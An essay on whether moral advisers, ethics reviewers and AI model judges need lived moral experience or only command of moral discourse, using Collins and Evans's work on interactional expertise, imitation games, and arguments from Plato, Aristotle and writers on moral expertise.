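# Do Ethical Advisers and Judges Need Moral Experience, or Only Command of Moral Discourse?

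## The question and the terms it needs

Interactional expertise is command of a field's language, gained by spending a long time among the people who practice it. It does not require being able to do what they do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced the term in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) to describe what a researcher picks up during long fieldwork among scientists. Collins holds that people with this command can often judge work in the field even if they have never done any. Whether that is also true of ethics is an open question that matters for counselors, ethics committees and, more recently, AI systems, which produce fluent moral talk without having led a moral life.

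Suppose Peter is looking after his father, who is dying of cancer at home. He promised never to send him to a hospice. Peter has slept badly for two months, his employer is losing patience, and he no longer trusts himself to measure out the morphine. He asks his friend Joan, who has never cared for a dying parent, whether he may break the promise. The same month, a hospital asks Joan to help review a proposed study in which researchers would interview people like Peter during a parent's last weeks. A software company also pays her to grade two answers its chatbot gave to a carer who had asked whether it was wicked to wish for the end to come.

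Joan acts as a moral adviser when she talks with Peter, because she is helping him decide what to do in his own situation. Her advice is for one family, and Peter and his father bear the consequences if it is bad. Much of her work is finding out what Peter has left out, such as whether his father would now release him from the promise.

For the hospital she is an ethics reviewer, which means she checks a plan or protocol against written ethical standards and recommends approval, change or refusal. The hospital relies on her recommendation, and so do the carers whom the researchers will interview, though the carers will never see it.

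Companies also give the grading to a model judge, an AI model that scores another model's outputs or picks the better of two answers. Developers use these judgments to evaluate or train a model, so a recurring flaw in them can affect everyone who later uses the trained model.

A lack of moral experience might do harm in one of these roles but not in another. An adviser has to think of a good answer herself, while a grader comparing two answers only has to pick the better one.

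### Tacit knowledge and two kinds of expertise

One thing Joan may lack is tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do and say but have not fully written down, or cannot. Peter can probably tell from his father's breathing whether he is in pain or only asleep, but would struggle to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognizing a face.

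Collins found a less everyday example in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser already working in the United States. No scientist succeeded from written sources alone, without personal contact with someone who knew how to build one. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) explain that the circuit diagrams did not show that the lead to the heavy capacitor had to be short. A builder working from a diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Builders who had learned from a group with a working laser tended to hang the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, so the laser might work even if nobody involved understood why the length mattered.

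The philosopher Tim Thornton's *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it is odd to call this knowledge if nobody knew the length of the lead was important. That is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't change the finding that the written account lacked something the job required, and that people got it through contact with others.

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a practice oneself and add to it, with or without formal qualifications. Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills with radioactive fallout. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and in some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to listen. Peter is in much the same position, because he cares for the dying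 every day without a certificate in it.

The early definition of interactional expertise was loose, requiring only enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological analysis. Some later writers wanted to keep it loose so that more members of the public would count as experts. Collins and Evans (2015) rejected this in *Expertise Revisited I*, where they define interactional expertise more strictly as the ability to talk the language of a practice, acquired through immersion in the practitioners' spoken conversation. Conversation cannot teach anyone to carry out the practice, but they argue that it can give people an understanding of the practice as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments.

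Practitioners normally have interactional expertise too, since they learned their craft partly by talking. Collins and Evans call someone who has interactional expertise but no practical experience a special interactional expert. Joan is not yet even a special interactional expert, but she could become one by spending several years with carers and hospice nurses.

If she once nursed a brother through a long recovery, she could also use that experience to think about Peter's position. This would be referred expertise, which is practical experience in one field used to manage or judge work in another. In a paper listed among Cardiff University's *Publications*, Collins and Gary Sanders applied the idea to directors of large scientific projects, who have to make decisions about sciences in which they have never done research.

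The border between talking and doing is not always clear. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) concede that they cannot draw it for literary criticism, or for peer reviewers, who mainly read and talk but plainly contribute to a science. Ethics has the same difficulty, because advising and reviewing are themselves practices. A hospital ethicist with twenty years on committees has contributory expertise in reviewing but may never have nursed anyone. The dispute here is about a different kind of experience. Contributory moral experience, as the term is used here, means having made moral decisions, acted on them, lived with the results and answered for them to other people.

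### Why reading is not enough

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans ranked five levels of expertise, with the two specialist kinds at the top. The lowest level is named after the facts printed on beer mats, and Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book, describes it as what a pub quiz requires. It does not equip anyone to act. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a summary of the scale, gives the example that knowing how the bishop moves does not make someone a chess player.

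| Level | What the person has | Applied to caring for a dying parent |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Isolated facts | Knows that morphine eases pain |
| Popular understanding | The gist, from journalism and popular books | Has read a carer's memoir |
| Primary source knowledge | Acquaintance with the specialist literature | Has read the journal articles on carers' exhaustion and grief |
| Interactional expertise | Command of the practitioners' talk | Has spent years in conversation with carers and nurses |
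| Contributory expertise | Ability to do the work and add to it | Has nursed a dying parent |

The first three levels require only what an educated adult already has, such as fluency in the language and the ability to use a library. The top two require the specialists' own tacit knowledge, so moving from the third level to the fourth takes a different kind of knowledge, which more reading cannot supply. Collins (2016) explains in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that a reader cannot grasp what a published paper means without knowing how specialists in the field regard it. Some journal papers look like all the others, but professionals ignore them.

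Collins tested this on a small group of physicists who study gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. He sent them a paper by a university physicist that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. One of them called it "professionally done" and said its author knew how to write a scientific paper. But they chose not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was subtly wrong, and the paper belonged to a campaign against relativity that they regarded as long dead. Hardly any of the knowledge they used to judge the paper is in the literature. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists absorb it mostly from talk within small groups that outsiders do not join.

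A reader who lacks this background can do great damage. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, read some genuine scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals and clinics from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children. He could not tell that specialists had already discounted the few scientists who thought the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. Martin Weinel, whose study of the case is also on the Cardiff University list, classes Mbeki's knowledge as primary source knowledge and calls the consequences for tens of thousands of babies tragic.

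It is less certain how far the argument applies to ethics. Its best examples come from sciences in which a small, closed group decides what is worth reading. Carers have no such group, and they share much of their talk in memoirs and online forums that anyone can read. Readers may therefore come to understand the world of carers better than that of gravitational wave physics, though they would still miss whatever carers say only to each other.

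### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The sufficiency claim is that interactional expertise is enough to perform a given role as well as a practitioner would. One could test this by giving the role's own task to two groups that are equally fluent in the talk of a practice, only one of which has experience of the practice. If the inexperienced group reliably does worse, the claim is false for that role.

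In the carers' case, one group might be people who have nursed a dying parent, and the other might be hospice chaplains and researchers who have spent years among carers but have never been carers themselves. An experimenter could test both groups as advisers by asking the people they advised, some months later, how the decision had turned out. The experimenter could test them as reviewers by planting flaws in a study protocol and counting how many each group found. Grading is harder to test because somebody has to decide which answer was better, and if former carers set that standard, the first group has an advantage from the start.

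Fluency is also hard to hold equal, because people who do a thing usually spend more time with others who do it and so hear more of the talk. Collins and Evans make this point against research that appeared to show that people more deeply immersed in practical work understand it better. The practice may have helped only by letting them hear other practitioners talk. A simple comparison of carers with everyone else would have the same defect. If the carers gave better advice, the cause might be what they had lived through or the hours they had spent talking to nurses.

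The possession claim holds that a particular system, such as a language model, has interactional expertise in ethics, so it may be true of some models and not others. The usual test is the imitation game, in which a judge questions a practitioner and a pretender and tries to tell from their answers which is which. A pretender who passes has shown command of the talk, but the game does not measure whether that pretender would give Peter good advice. Collins and Evans suggest other checks, including how long the candidate has spent immersed in the specialists' conversation and whether the candidate can tell credible publications from the rest without having the difference explained.

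A language model becomes fluent in two main stages. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. They then have people rank alternative answers, train a second model to predict the rankings, and use its scores to train the first model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) regards the second stage as a late substitute for an upbringing, and Collins and Thorne argue that models still lack the spoken discourse in which experts form their judgment. If they are right, even a language model that writes very well is at the third level of the scale.

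Anyone who argues from a model's command of moral talk to its fitness as an adviser needs both claims. If such command is enough for advising but the model doesn't really have it, Peter would be getting advice from something like a very well-read outsider, with Mbeki's weakness. If the model has full command but advising takes more than talk, it would sound exactly like an experienced friend but miss things that such a friend would notice. A developer could avoid this argument by measuring the model's advice directly. A good result would count in the model's favor whatever the explanation, but only for the kinds of case tested.

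### Why ethics is an unusual field

Very few people do gravitational wave physics, so it is easy to find someone who talks about it without doing it, but almost everyone who talks about ethics has also practised it. Collins counts understanding the moral code as a "basic ubiquitous expertise", which children acquire mainly in the family, along with their native language. By adulthood, nearly everyone has broken a promise and had to answer for it. Joan has never nursed a dying parent, but she knows what it is to let someone down. Studies of people can therefore do little more than compare those who have been through a particular situation with those who have not. If Joan advised Peter as well as a former carer would, she might be drawing on the rest of her moral experience and not just on her command of moral talk.

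A language model might be the missing case, a fluent speaker with no moral practice. It had no childhood and has never had to give anything up to keep a promise. A model that carries out tasks does act, and its actions affect people, but it does not have to live with them afterward as Peter will have to live with his decision. If a model with no moral experience advised people as well as experienced humans do, that would support the sufficiency claim more strongly than any result about Joan. Bad advice would be harder to interpret, because it could result from either the lack of experience or an incomplete mastery of moral discourse.

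## Collins's case that non-practitioners can judge

Collins never studied physics beyond school. After years of fieldwork among gravitational wave physicists, he noticed over lunch that he was keeping up with their technical conversation. Crease (2007) reports in *Experts* that Collins accepted that the physicists would never give him a job, but thought a listener would have struggled to spot the outsider. Collins calls this ability "walking the talk", meaning more than fluent chatter but less than doing physics. He claims more broadly that people who can talk like this can also judge.

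### From language to judgment

The argument has four steps.

1. A community's language and its practices together make up a form of life, which is a shared way of acting and of understanding the world. There would be no language of tennis if nobody played tennis.
2. An individual can nevertheless acquire the community's understanding through its language alone. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle, because it separates what people learn by talking from what they learn by doing.
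3. Understanding gained in this way can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments.
4. Much expert judgment already depends on it. Peer reviewers, committee members, managers of large projects and coaches who have never played the sport all judge work that they do not do themselves.

The idea of a form of life comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins agrees that a society of talking lions would have no use for our word "chair", since lions' knees do not bend as ours do. But he thinks a single talking lion cub, brought up among people, would learn to recognize chairs even though it could not sit on one.

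Collins developed this argument in the 1990s during a dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, yet she had learned to speak fluently through conversation. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but still thought computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up in a society.

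Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that the bodies of a community's members shape its language, but that an individual can learn the language without having a body like theirs. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, objected that Collins misunderstands what it is to have a body. Selinger and Dreyfus argued that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and could extrapolate from what it taught her. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, later accepted for the sake of argument that Madeleine had all the bodily experience her defenders described. They asked how she could then have understood other people's lives except by talking to them.

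That is a good reply for chairs or tennis, but Madeleine is a poor precedent for ethics, because her disabilities kept her from many practices but not from moral life. Ribeiro and Lima, two critics of Collins and Evans, point out that she was a daughter and a friend, that she had felt loved and hated, and that she thanked people who were kind to her. Collins and Evans accepted this description.

Collins and Evans also offer an example of technical judgment. Collins once visited TAMA, a gravitational wave detector in Tokyo that had unexplained noise. Many people blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of a long metal tube. His host told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube did not change the detector's output. At a later conference, Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, the much larger American detectors, repeated the stray light theory. Collins told him about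 the shaking, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins cannot remember whether he ever shook the tube himself, but he and Evans argue that this makes no difference, since a description was enough to convince Sanders. The story shows that an outsider can recognize which fact will settle an argument. It is weaker evidence that Collins could have reached the judgment alone, because he was passing on his host's.

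The fourth step relies partly on what Collins saw at high-level meetings about gravitational wave research, including some at the US National Science Foundation. He reports that the participants did no calculations or experiments and only talked, at most summarizing the results of such work. Francis Halzen, a theoretician who directs a $270 million neutrino detector buried in the ice at the South Pole, told Collins that he had never been there. But Halzen had often visited the laboratory in Wisconsin where engineers were building the components, because he needed to talk to them.

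Halzen is still a physicist, though, and so are most people who review physics papers. They judge work outside their own specialty, but nearly all of them have practiced some science, so a coach who has never played is a better example of a non-practitioner who can judge.

### The strong interactional hypothesis

According to the strong interactional hypothesis, the boldest version of the claim, someone with interactional expertise alone can, in principle, become so fluent in a field's language that nobody could distinguish them from a full contributory expert "in any test involving language alone". The hypothesis covers fluency, not whether the two people would make equally good decisions, so the third step of the argument needs separate support.

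Collins and Evans present the hypothesis as a bold conjecture, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense of a risky claim that researchers should try to refute. It is hard to test, because researchers have to show that a candidate who fails had every opportunity to learn the language, and that a candidate who passes learned only from talk. Collins and Evans now think the hypothesis needs changing to allow for conditions present from birth that affect early brain development. They also suspect that fluency without practice is parasitic, because it would decay or become distorted if the speaker lost touch with practitioners.

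### Judging with less than full fluency

*Rethinking Expertise* also describes kinds of judgment that require less. One is technical connoisseurship, the ability of someone who uses or commissions a thing to tell whether it is well made. A householder who could not tile a bathroom can still see whether the tiler has done it properly. Likewise, after two months in bed, Peter's father might be able to tell good nursing from bad.

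Another is downward discrimination, in which people who know a little recognize someone who knows less. Collins and colleagues give the example of a protester who said that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Someone who knows very little science can see the mistake. This kind of judgment works only downward, so Joan could use it to reject a chatbot's answer that got a basic fact about morphine wrong, but not to choose between two answers that both showed more understanding of carers than she has.

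The third kind is referred expertise, which Collins, Evans and Weinel divided in their 2016 paper into technical knowledge and knowledge of scientists. A physicist who moves from particle physics to manage a gravitational wave project brings both, but has to learn the new field's language before using the technical knowledge there. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) describes a similar model, in which astrophysicists join the gravitational wave community, learn to discuss its physics and bring their old expertise with them. Knowledge of scientists transfers without any new language. Someone who has run one laboratory knows that people promoting a pet method tend to call it simple and ready to use while insisting that nobody else's will work, and knows when to discount this.

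If Joan nursed her brother, she is in a similar position. Her memory of being too tired to think straight probably applies to Peter's case with little adjustment. But what she learned about recovery might mislead her about dying, unless she first listens to people who have been through it.

### What the imitation games measured

In 2004 Collins and Evans began using imitation games to test for interactional expertise, starting with color blindness and perfect pitch. Each game had two versions. In one, color-blind people pretended to see colors normally, and a judge with normal color vision questioned them alongside someone who did. In the other, people with normal color vision pretended to be color-blind, and a color-blind judge questioned them. Color-blind people have heard others talk about color all their lives, while few others have spent much time hearing what color blindness is like.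 The researchers therefore expected the color-blind pretenders to do better than those with normal color vision, and judges did no better than chance at identifying the color-blind pretenders.

The perfect-pitch game followed the same plan. People who can name a note on hearing it have always lived among people who cannot, so they should find it easy to pretend that they can't either. People without perfect pitch rarely spend time among those who have it, so they should give themselves away when they pretend to have it.

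Ribeiro and Lima argue that such results may reflect the judges' skill more than the pretenders' knowledge. A color-blind judge knows that other people wrongly suppose the color-blind read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, and can ask a question about this to catch a pretender. Collins and Evans now agree that the judge affects the result. But they point out that a color-blind judge could only have learned what other people suppose by talking to them, and that this is also interactional expertise. Even when the judge is weak, the pretender still has to give a plausible answer.

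The hardest test involved blind people. Collins and Evans did not really believe the strong interactional hypothesis and hoped to find the point at which it failed. Their participants had lost their sight in early childhood, and the judges were told to ask only about adult life. One sighted judge asked how accurately a person can tell whether a tennis ball touched the line or landed a millimeter or two outside it. A blind participant replied that players are often badly placed to judge, because they are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimeter. Blind people did much better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind, and Collins and Evans were surprised to find no point at which the hypothesis failed.

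Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), a separate group, later tried a related method in *The modified imitation game*. They asked blind and sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. New participants then judged which descriptions were genuine. They included blind people, sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, and sighted people who seldom met anyone blind. The researchers found evidence that people can acquire the relevant tacit knowledge through immersion in the group that has it.

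Collins's own game attracted the most attention. A gravitational wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered by email. Nine others in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* ran the story in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) also described him as having fooled the panel. Collins objected to the idea that this was a hoax, because he thought he had shown genuine understanding.

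The rules helped Collins by barring mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The organizers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. These restrictions make sense for testing conversational understanding, but they also removed the easiest ways to expose someone who cannot do the work.

### A test of Collins as a judge

By 2015 Collins was spending much less time with the physicists and suspected that his expertise had faded. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes a more elaborate test. A Cardiff physics professor set eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change with ten times the laser power, and another asked what it would mean if five years of observation found nothing. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers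 and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each anonymous answer from 1 (someone who does not know the physics) to 4 (someone who does), so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Score from 4 gravitational wave physicists | Score from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Score from 2 other social scientists | Score from Collins |
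|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational wave physicists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above everyone else. The social scientists with no background gave all four groups similar scores, which suggests that people who do not know a field's language cannot tell its experts from articulate outsiders.

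The last column is the most relevant because it shows how Collins judged other people's answers. He ranked the other three groups in the same order as the physicists did, with an even wider gap between specialists and the rest. This is direct evidence that someone who has never practiced a science can recognize good answers in it, though it comes from one man and eight questions.

Collins also marked down correct answers because his own knowledge was out of date. One question asked which sources of noise a detector could avoid by being underground, and he thought the physicists had it wrong. He had in mind the wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. He discovered only after many inquiries that this had been the accepted view a decade earlier, when he was more deeply involved. Physicists had since decided that the effect was small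 and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

Collins believed a short conversation could have filled gaps of this kind. He worried more that he no longer knew the people. When the first detection came in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 scientists in the first two days and roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he didn't know the writer, he often could not tell how seriously to take an email.

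Passing an imitation game shows that a pretender can talk like a practitioner, but the pretender's verdicts could still be worse. The physicists asked for explanations, and nobody had to decide whether to fund a detector and then find out whether it worked. A pretender could also pass by repeating an error that the whole field shares. Joan might learn what carers usually tell one another about broken promises and convince a panel of carers that she had been a carer, even if the usual answer was wrong for Peter.

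### The dispute over peer review

The reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* for Physics World accepted that Collins could talk like a physicist but denied that this would make him a good referee. The reviewer argued that a professional physicist from another field would do better, having experience of doing physics and general skills in mathematics, instruments and data. Collins and Evans had claimed that many physicists hardly need mathematics. The reviewer put this claim to an experimental gravitational wave physicist, who replied that mathematics was central to his work.

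The astronomers and astrophysicists in Collins's 2015 test were the sort of people the reviewer had in mind, yet the specialists gave them only two points more than the social scientists. The best of the astronomers and astrophysicists had learned about the field partly by reading papers for peer review and policy committees. Collins later asked two physicists from another university, one in optics and one in particle physics, to mark the answers. One gave scores that were close to random. The other gave the gravitational wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19.

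Collins found that last result puzzling and wondered whether the marker had responded to style. The result could also support the reviewer's view, since this outside physicist distinguished those who do gravitational wave physics from those who only talk about it, which the specialists had not done. One marker is too few to decide. None of the questions required anyone to check a calculation, the task at which the reviewer expected a physicist to do better.

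The two sides may be describing different parts of a referee's job. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) repeats Collins's suggestion that he would be more likely than a half-trained graduate student to recognize which problems matter to the field, though perhaps not which solutions do. A fluent outsider may therefore be good at judging whether a paper is worth writing, while a physicist from another specialty may be better at finding the faulty step in it. An ethics reviewer also does both kinds of work. Knowing what carers worry about would help Joan see that researchers are asking the wrong questions, but she might still miss a flaw in their plan for obtaining consent.

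### Whether judging is itself a contribution

Peer reviewers are another difficulty for Collins, because he counts them as mainly interactional experts, yet a good review improves the science. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction between the two kinds of expertise useful but vague and in places inconsistent. Goddiksen asks, for instance, whether an outsider whose suggestion in conversation solves a physicist's problem becomes a contributory expert.

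One possible test is whether the work would earn someone authorship of a paper. Duarte studied laboratories that reconstruct past climates, where authorship went to people whose contributions required command of the field's language, and not to the technicians who washed sediment cores and prepared samples without needing to understand the theory. But Reyes-Galindo and Duarte concede that this test might also include managers of large projects, whose expertise is mainly interactional, so it makes the distinction no clearer.

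Collins, Evans and Weinel could not settle the boundary either, and suggested that the problem might be "philosophically irritating" without causing serious trouble in the real world. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) still describe the boundary as fuzzy, particularly where the practice itself consists of language.

It causes more trouble in ethics than they suggest. If an experienced reviewer counts as a practitioner of reviewing, the fourth step of Collins's argument proves less than it seemed to. Reviewers may have become good by writing reviews and seeing editors overrule them or authors prove them wrong. Their skill would then come partly from practice, though not from the practice they are judging.

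### How strict the definition should be

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, think that Collins and Evans ask too much of interactional experts, and want to return to the looser early definition. They argue that the imitation game has become the mark of interactional expertise, and that testing whether someone sounds exactly like the insiders would screen out the different perspective that makes an outsider valuable. They also expect a wider range of participants to improve the science.

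Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement. Most of their experiments compare the pass rates of groups, which reveal little about any one person, and they accept that few fieldworkers could match Collins's decade of immersion. They suggest that people who claim the expertise should ask themselves whether they could pass under ideal conditions and, if not, which questions they would fail on.

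Collins and Evans's main objection is that the looser definition cannot exclude anyone. Their example is parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. These parents had much at stake and vivid experience of their child's symptoms, and many believed they understood the science, but none of this enabled them to tell which papers specialists took seriously. Collins and Evans say any sound definition must exclude such parents from the technical question of what caused the autism. Ten years earlier, Selinger and Mix had made a similar complaint against Collins himself, arguing that he weakened the idea by treating activists, journalists, critics and sociologists as equals in knowledge.

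Goddiksen would loosen the definition in a different way, by allowing people to acquire a basic form of interactional expertise from classes and publications. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte answer with Collins's 2010 distinction between three types of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that people could write down but don't, and the second is bodily skill. A determined student might pick up either without joining a research community. The third is collective knowledge, which a group maintains and newcomers acquire only by taking part in the group's life. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte say sociologists have repeatedly shown that taking part is necessary, but also that this follows from the nature of collective knowledge. If it is true by definition, fieldwork cannot support it, and one still has to find out how much of a given field's knowledge is collective.

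Plaisance and Kennedy's argument is stronger for ethics than for physics. A hospital might want a carer on its committee because she would notice things the other members do not, even if she sounded nothing like an ethicist. Collins and Evans can accept this, because they would say she brings contributory expertise of her own, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did. The two sides would then agree about who should be on the committee and disagree only about what to call her knowledge.

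### Who should decide

Even a fluent outsider with sound judgment may not be the right person to make a decision. Collins reached this conclusion after arguing in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether the team understood noise well enough to build detectors with arms four kilometers long. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the team needed to do more research on a prototype with 40-meter arms, and Collins argued his side. Barish made a strong case that the prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level and that arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

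Collins stops his annotated transcript at this point and invites readers to work out what he said next. If they can't, he warns, they understand less than his clear explanations have led them to think. He had asked whether the prototype used power recycling, a technique for increasing the amount of laser light inside the instrument. It didn't, and the big detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether adding it could introduce new noise. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this technical noise, which is tedious to remove, and insisted that no fundamental source of noise remained unknown.

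Collins had held his ground against Barish, the project's director, but in *Gravity's Shadow*, his 2004 history of the field, he concluded that interactional expertise is almost never "a sufficient basis to make judgments of this sort". He wrote that Barish would act on his own opinion and have to take responsibility for it, whereas "nothing turns on what I think".

Collins and Evans call this a sociological reason, meaning that the problem was Collins's position, not a lack of understanding. Position and understanding may be hard to separate. Collins observed that scientists who have to act learn to discount their uncertainties and live with the chance of being wrong. If responsibility changes how people weigh doubts, someone who has never had that responsibility may weigh them differently, however well they discuss the subject.

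This limit affects Joan's work as a judge more than her other two jobs. Peter will make his own decision after hearing her advice, and the hospital can reject her recommendation. But when a developer uses her scores to train a chatbot, the scores may take effect without anyone reviewing them, which makes her more like Barish than Collins.

Collins allowed one possible exception. He imagined that gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines. Scientists might still be right to dismiss weak evidence of strong waves in physics, but the public would need to know how much doubt remained. An informed outsider might be better than the scientists at making that doubt clear. He and Evans added that the outsider should influence how scientists present the uncertainty to politicians, but not what they conclude about the waves.

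The argument depends on a distinction between the technical and political phases of a public decision. In the technical phase, people try to establish what is true, and only those with relevant expertise or experience are entitled to take part. In the political phase, they settle preferences and priorities, and having a stake is enough. Collins and colleagues give the example of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Campaigners prevented its owners from sinking it, although all parties to the technical debate eventually agreed that disposal at sea would have done less ecological damage. If some campaigners believed that the sea should be kept pure, Collins and colleagues consider that a legitimate political aim, which no technical argument could refute. They object only to presenting it as a finding about pollution.

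Collins's case for the fluent outsider is about the technical phase, but much of ethics seems to belong to the political phase. Whether interviews would distress carers in a parent's last weeks is a question of fact, and Joan might learn to answer it by listening to carers for long enough. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo recommend that scientists listen in this way, because research groups usually cannot include a member of every community whose knowledge they need. Whether the study is worth the distress is a different kind of question. On Collins's account, carers have a claim to help answer it because the distress is theirs, and Joan does not gain that claim by understanding them, however well she does so.

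## Philosophical arguments about moral experience

Long before Collins posed his question, Plato and Aristotle asked whether a judge needs first-hand experience of what he judges. Each gave different answers for different fields.

### Plato and Aristotle on judges

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and Glaucon discuss what doctors and judges an ideal city would need. Glaucon suggests that the best doctors will have treated the most people, and that the best judges will have mixed with people of every kind. Socrates replies that a doctor would be most skilled if he had studied medicine and seen many sick bodies since childhood, and had also suffered every disease himself. His own bad health would not impair his work, because he treats bodies with his mind. But a judge, he says, "rules soul with soul", so a history of wrongdoing would damage the soul he judges with.

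Plato admits that good people are easily deceived when young, because they find nothing in themselves that resembles the motives of the wicked. He concludes that a judge should be old and should have learned about injustice late, by studying it for many years in other people.

A judge who has committed many injustices does well among people like him, but he looks stupid among good people because he measures them against himself and distrusts them for no reason. Similarly, a friend of Peter's who had sent her own father to a hospice out of impatience might suspect Peter of the same motive.

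This gives the sufficiency claim only limited support. Plato's judge has never done wrong himself and makes up for that lack of experience by long observation. But he has a lifetime of other moral experience, and Plato thinks his good character enables him to understand both virtue and vice. The translator Paul Shorey cites George Eliot's remark in *Adam Bede* that the higher nature learns to understand the lower only through much hard experience. Joan need not have broken a promise to a dying parent to judge Peter fairly, but Plato gives no reason to think that someone with no moral life could judge him fairly.

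In Book 1 of *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that lectures on political wisdom, which for him includes ethics, are wasted on the young because the lectures start from the actions that make up a life, and young people have too little experience of these. The young also follow their feelings, so they will not act on what they learn, and action is the purpose of studying ethics. Aristotle adds that people of immature character have the same trouble at any age.

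Only the lack of experience is relevant to advisers and judges. If Joan gives Peter good advice, being too weak to follow it herself does not make the advice worse. Aristotle also leaves open how much of the experience must be one's own, since he has just said that a person educated in a subject is a good judge of it.

Aristotle is stricter at the end of the same work. He says that people experienced in a craft judge its products rightly and understand how the maker achieved them, while inexperienced people can hope at most to see whether a work, such as a painting, is well or badly made. Collections of laws, like medical textbooks, are therefore useful to people with practiced judgment, but other readers will not judge rightly unless they happen to have a natural gift.

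Like Collins, Aristotle thinks reading is not enough, but his remedy is practice rather than conversation. His view would also matter more for some of Joan's jobs than for others. To grade two chatbot answers, she may only have to see which is better made, and Aristotle allows that inexperienced people can often do this. But to tell the company how to fix the worse answer, she would need to understand how good advice is put together.

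Aristotle seems to take the other side when he defends popular government. He considers the objection that only doctors should judge a doctor's work, and so only qualified people should choose officials. He replies that ordinary people may judge better as a group than a few experts. He also says that people think someone who has only studied medicine can judge it as well as a practitioner can. And in some arts, he says, the best judge is the user, as when a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, or a guest judges a dinner better than the cook.

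Aristotle's dinner guest has eaten the meal he judges, so he doesn't show that people without experience can judge. In Peter's case, the guests are Peter and his father, who have to live with whatever Peter decides. Joan, who has neither cooked nor eaten, is more like the person who has studied medicine. Aristotle mentions that person only in passing and doesn't explain how he came to judge so well.

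### Judging well and living well

Modern philosophers have mostly asked whether there are moral experts at all, and they disagree partly because they use "moral expert" for different abilities. In *What is an expert?* (1993), Weinstein distinguishes the ability to give strong justifications for claims in a field from the ability to perform a skill well by the standards of a practice. In 1994 Weinstein applied the distinction to ethics, separating people who are good at justifying moral judgments from people who are good at living.

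Driver (2013), in *Moral Expertise*, distinguishes expertise in moral judgment, in moral action and in the analysis of morality. Someone who acts well may be no better than others at judging or analyzing. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, explains Driver's comparison with language, in which a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet are all experts but each may lack the others' skills. Driver also thinks that a person is an expert only relative to some comparison group. For example, Joan might be an expert on promises compared with a teenager but a beginner compared with a hospice nurse.

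Cholbi points out that a person might know a great deal about right and wrong without giving others good reason to trust her advice. He also argues that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and use it to support her advice. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, Joan would have to be a utilitarian to advise Peter as an expert. Her lack of nursing experience would then matter less than her choice of theory. But philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, so Peter could not easily tell whether she qualified.

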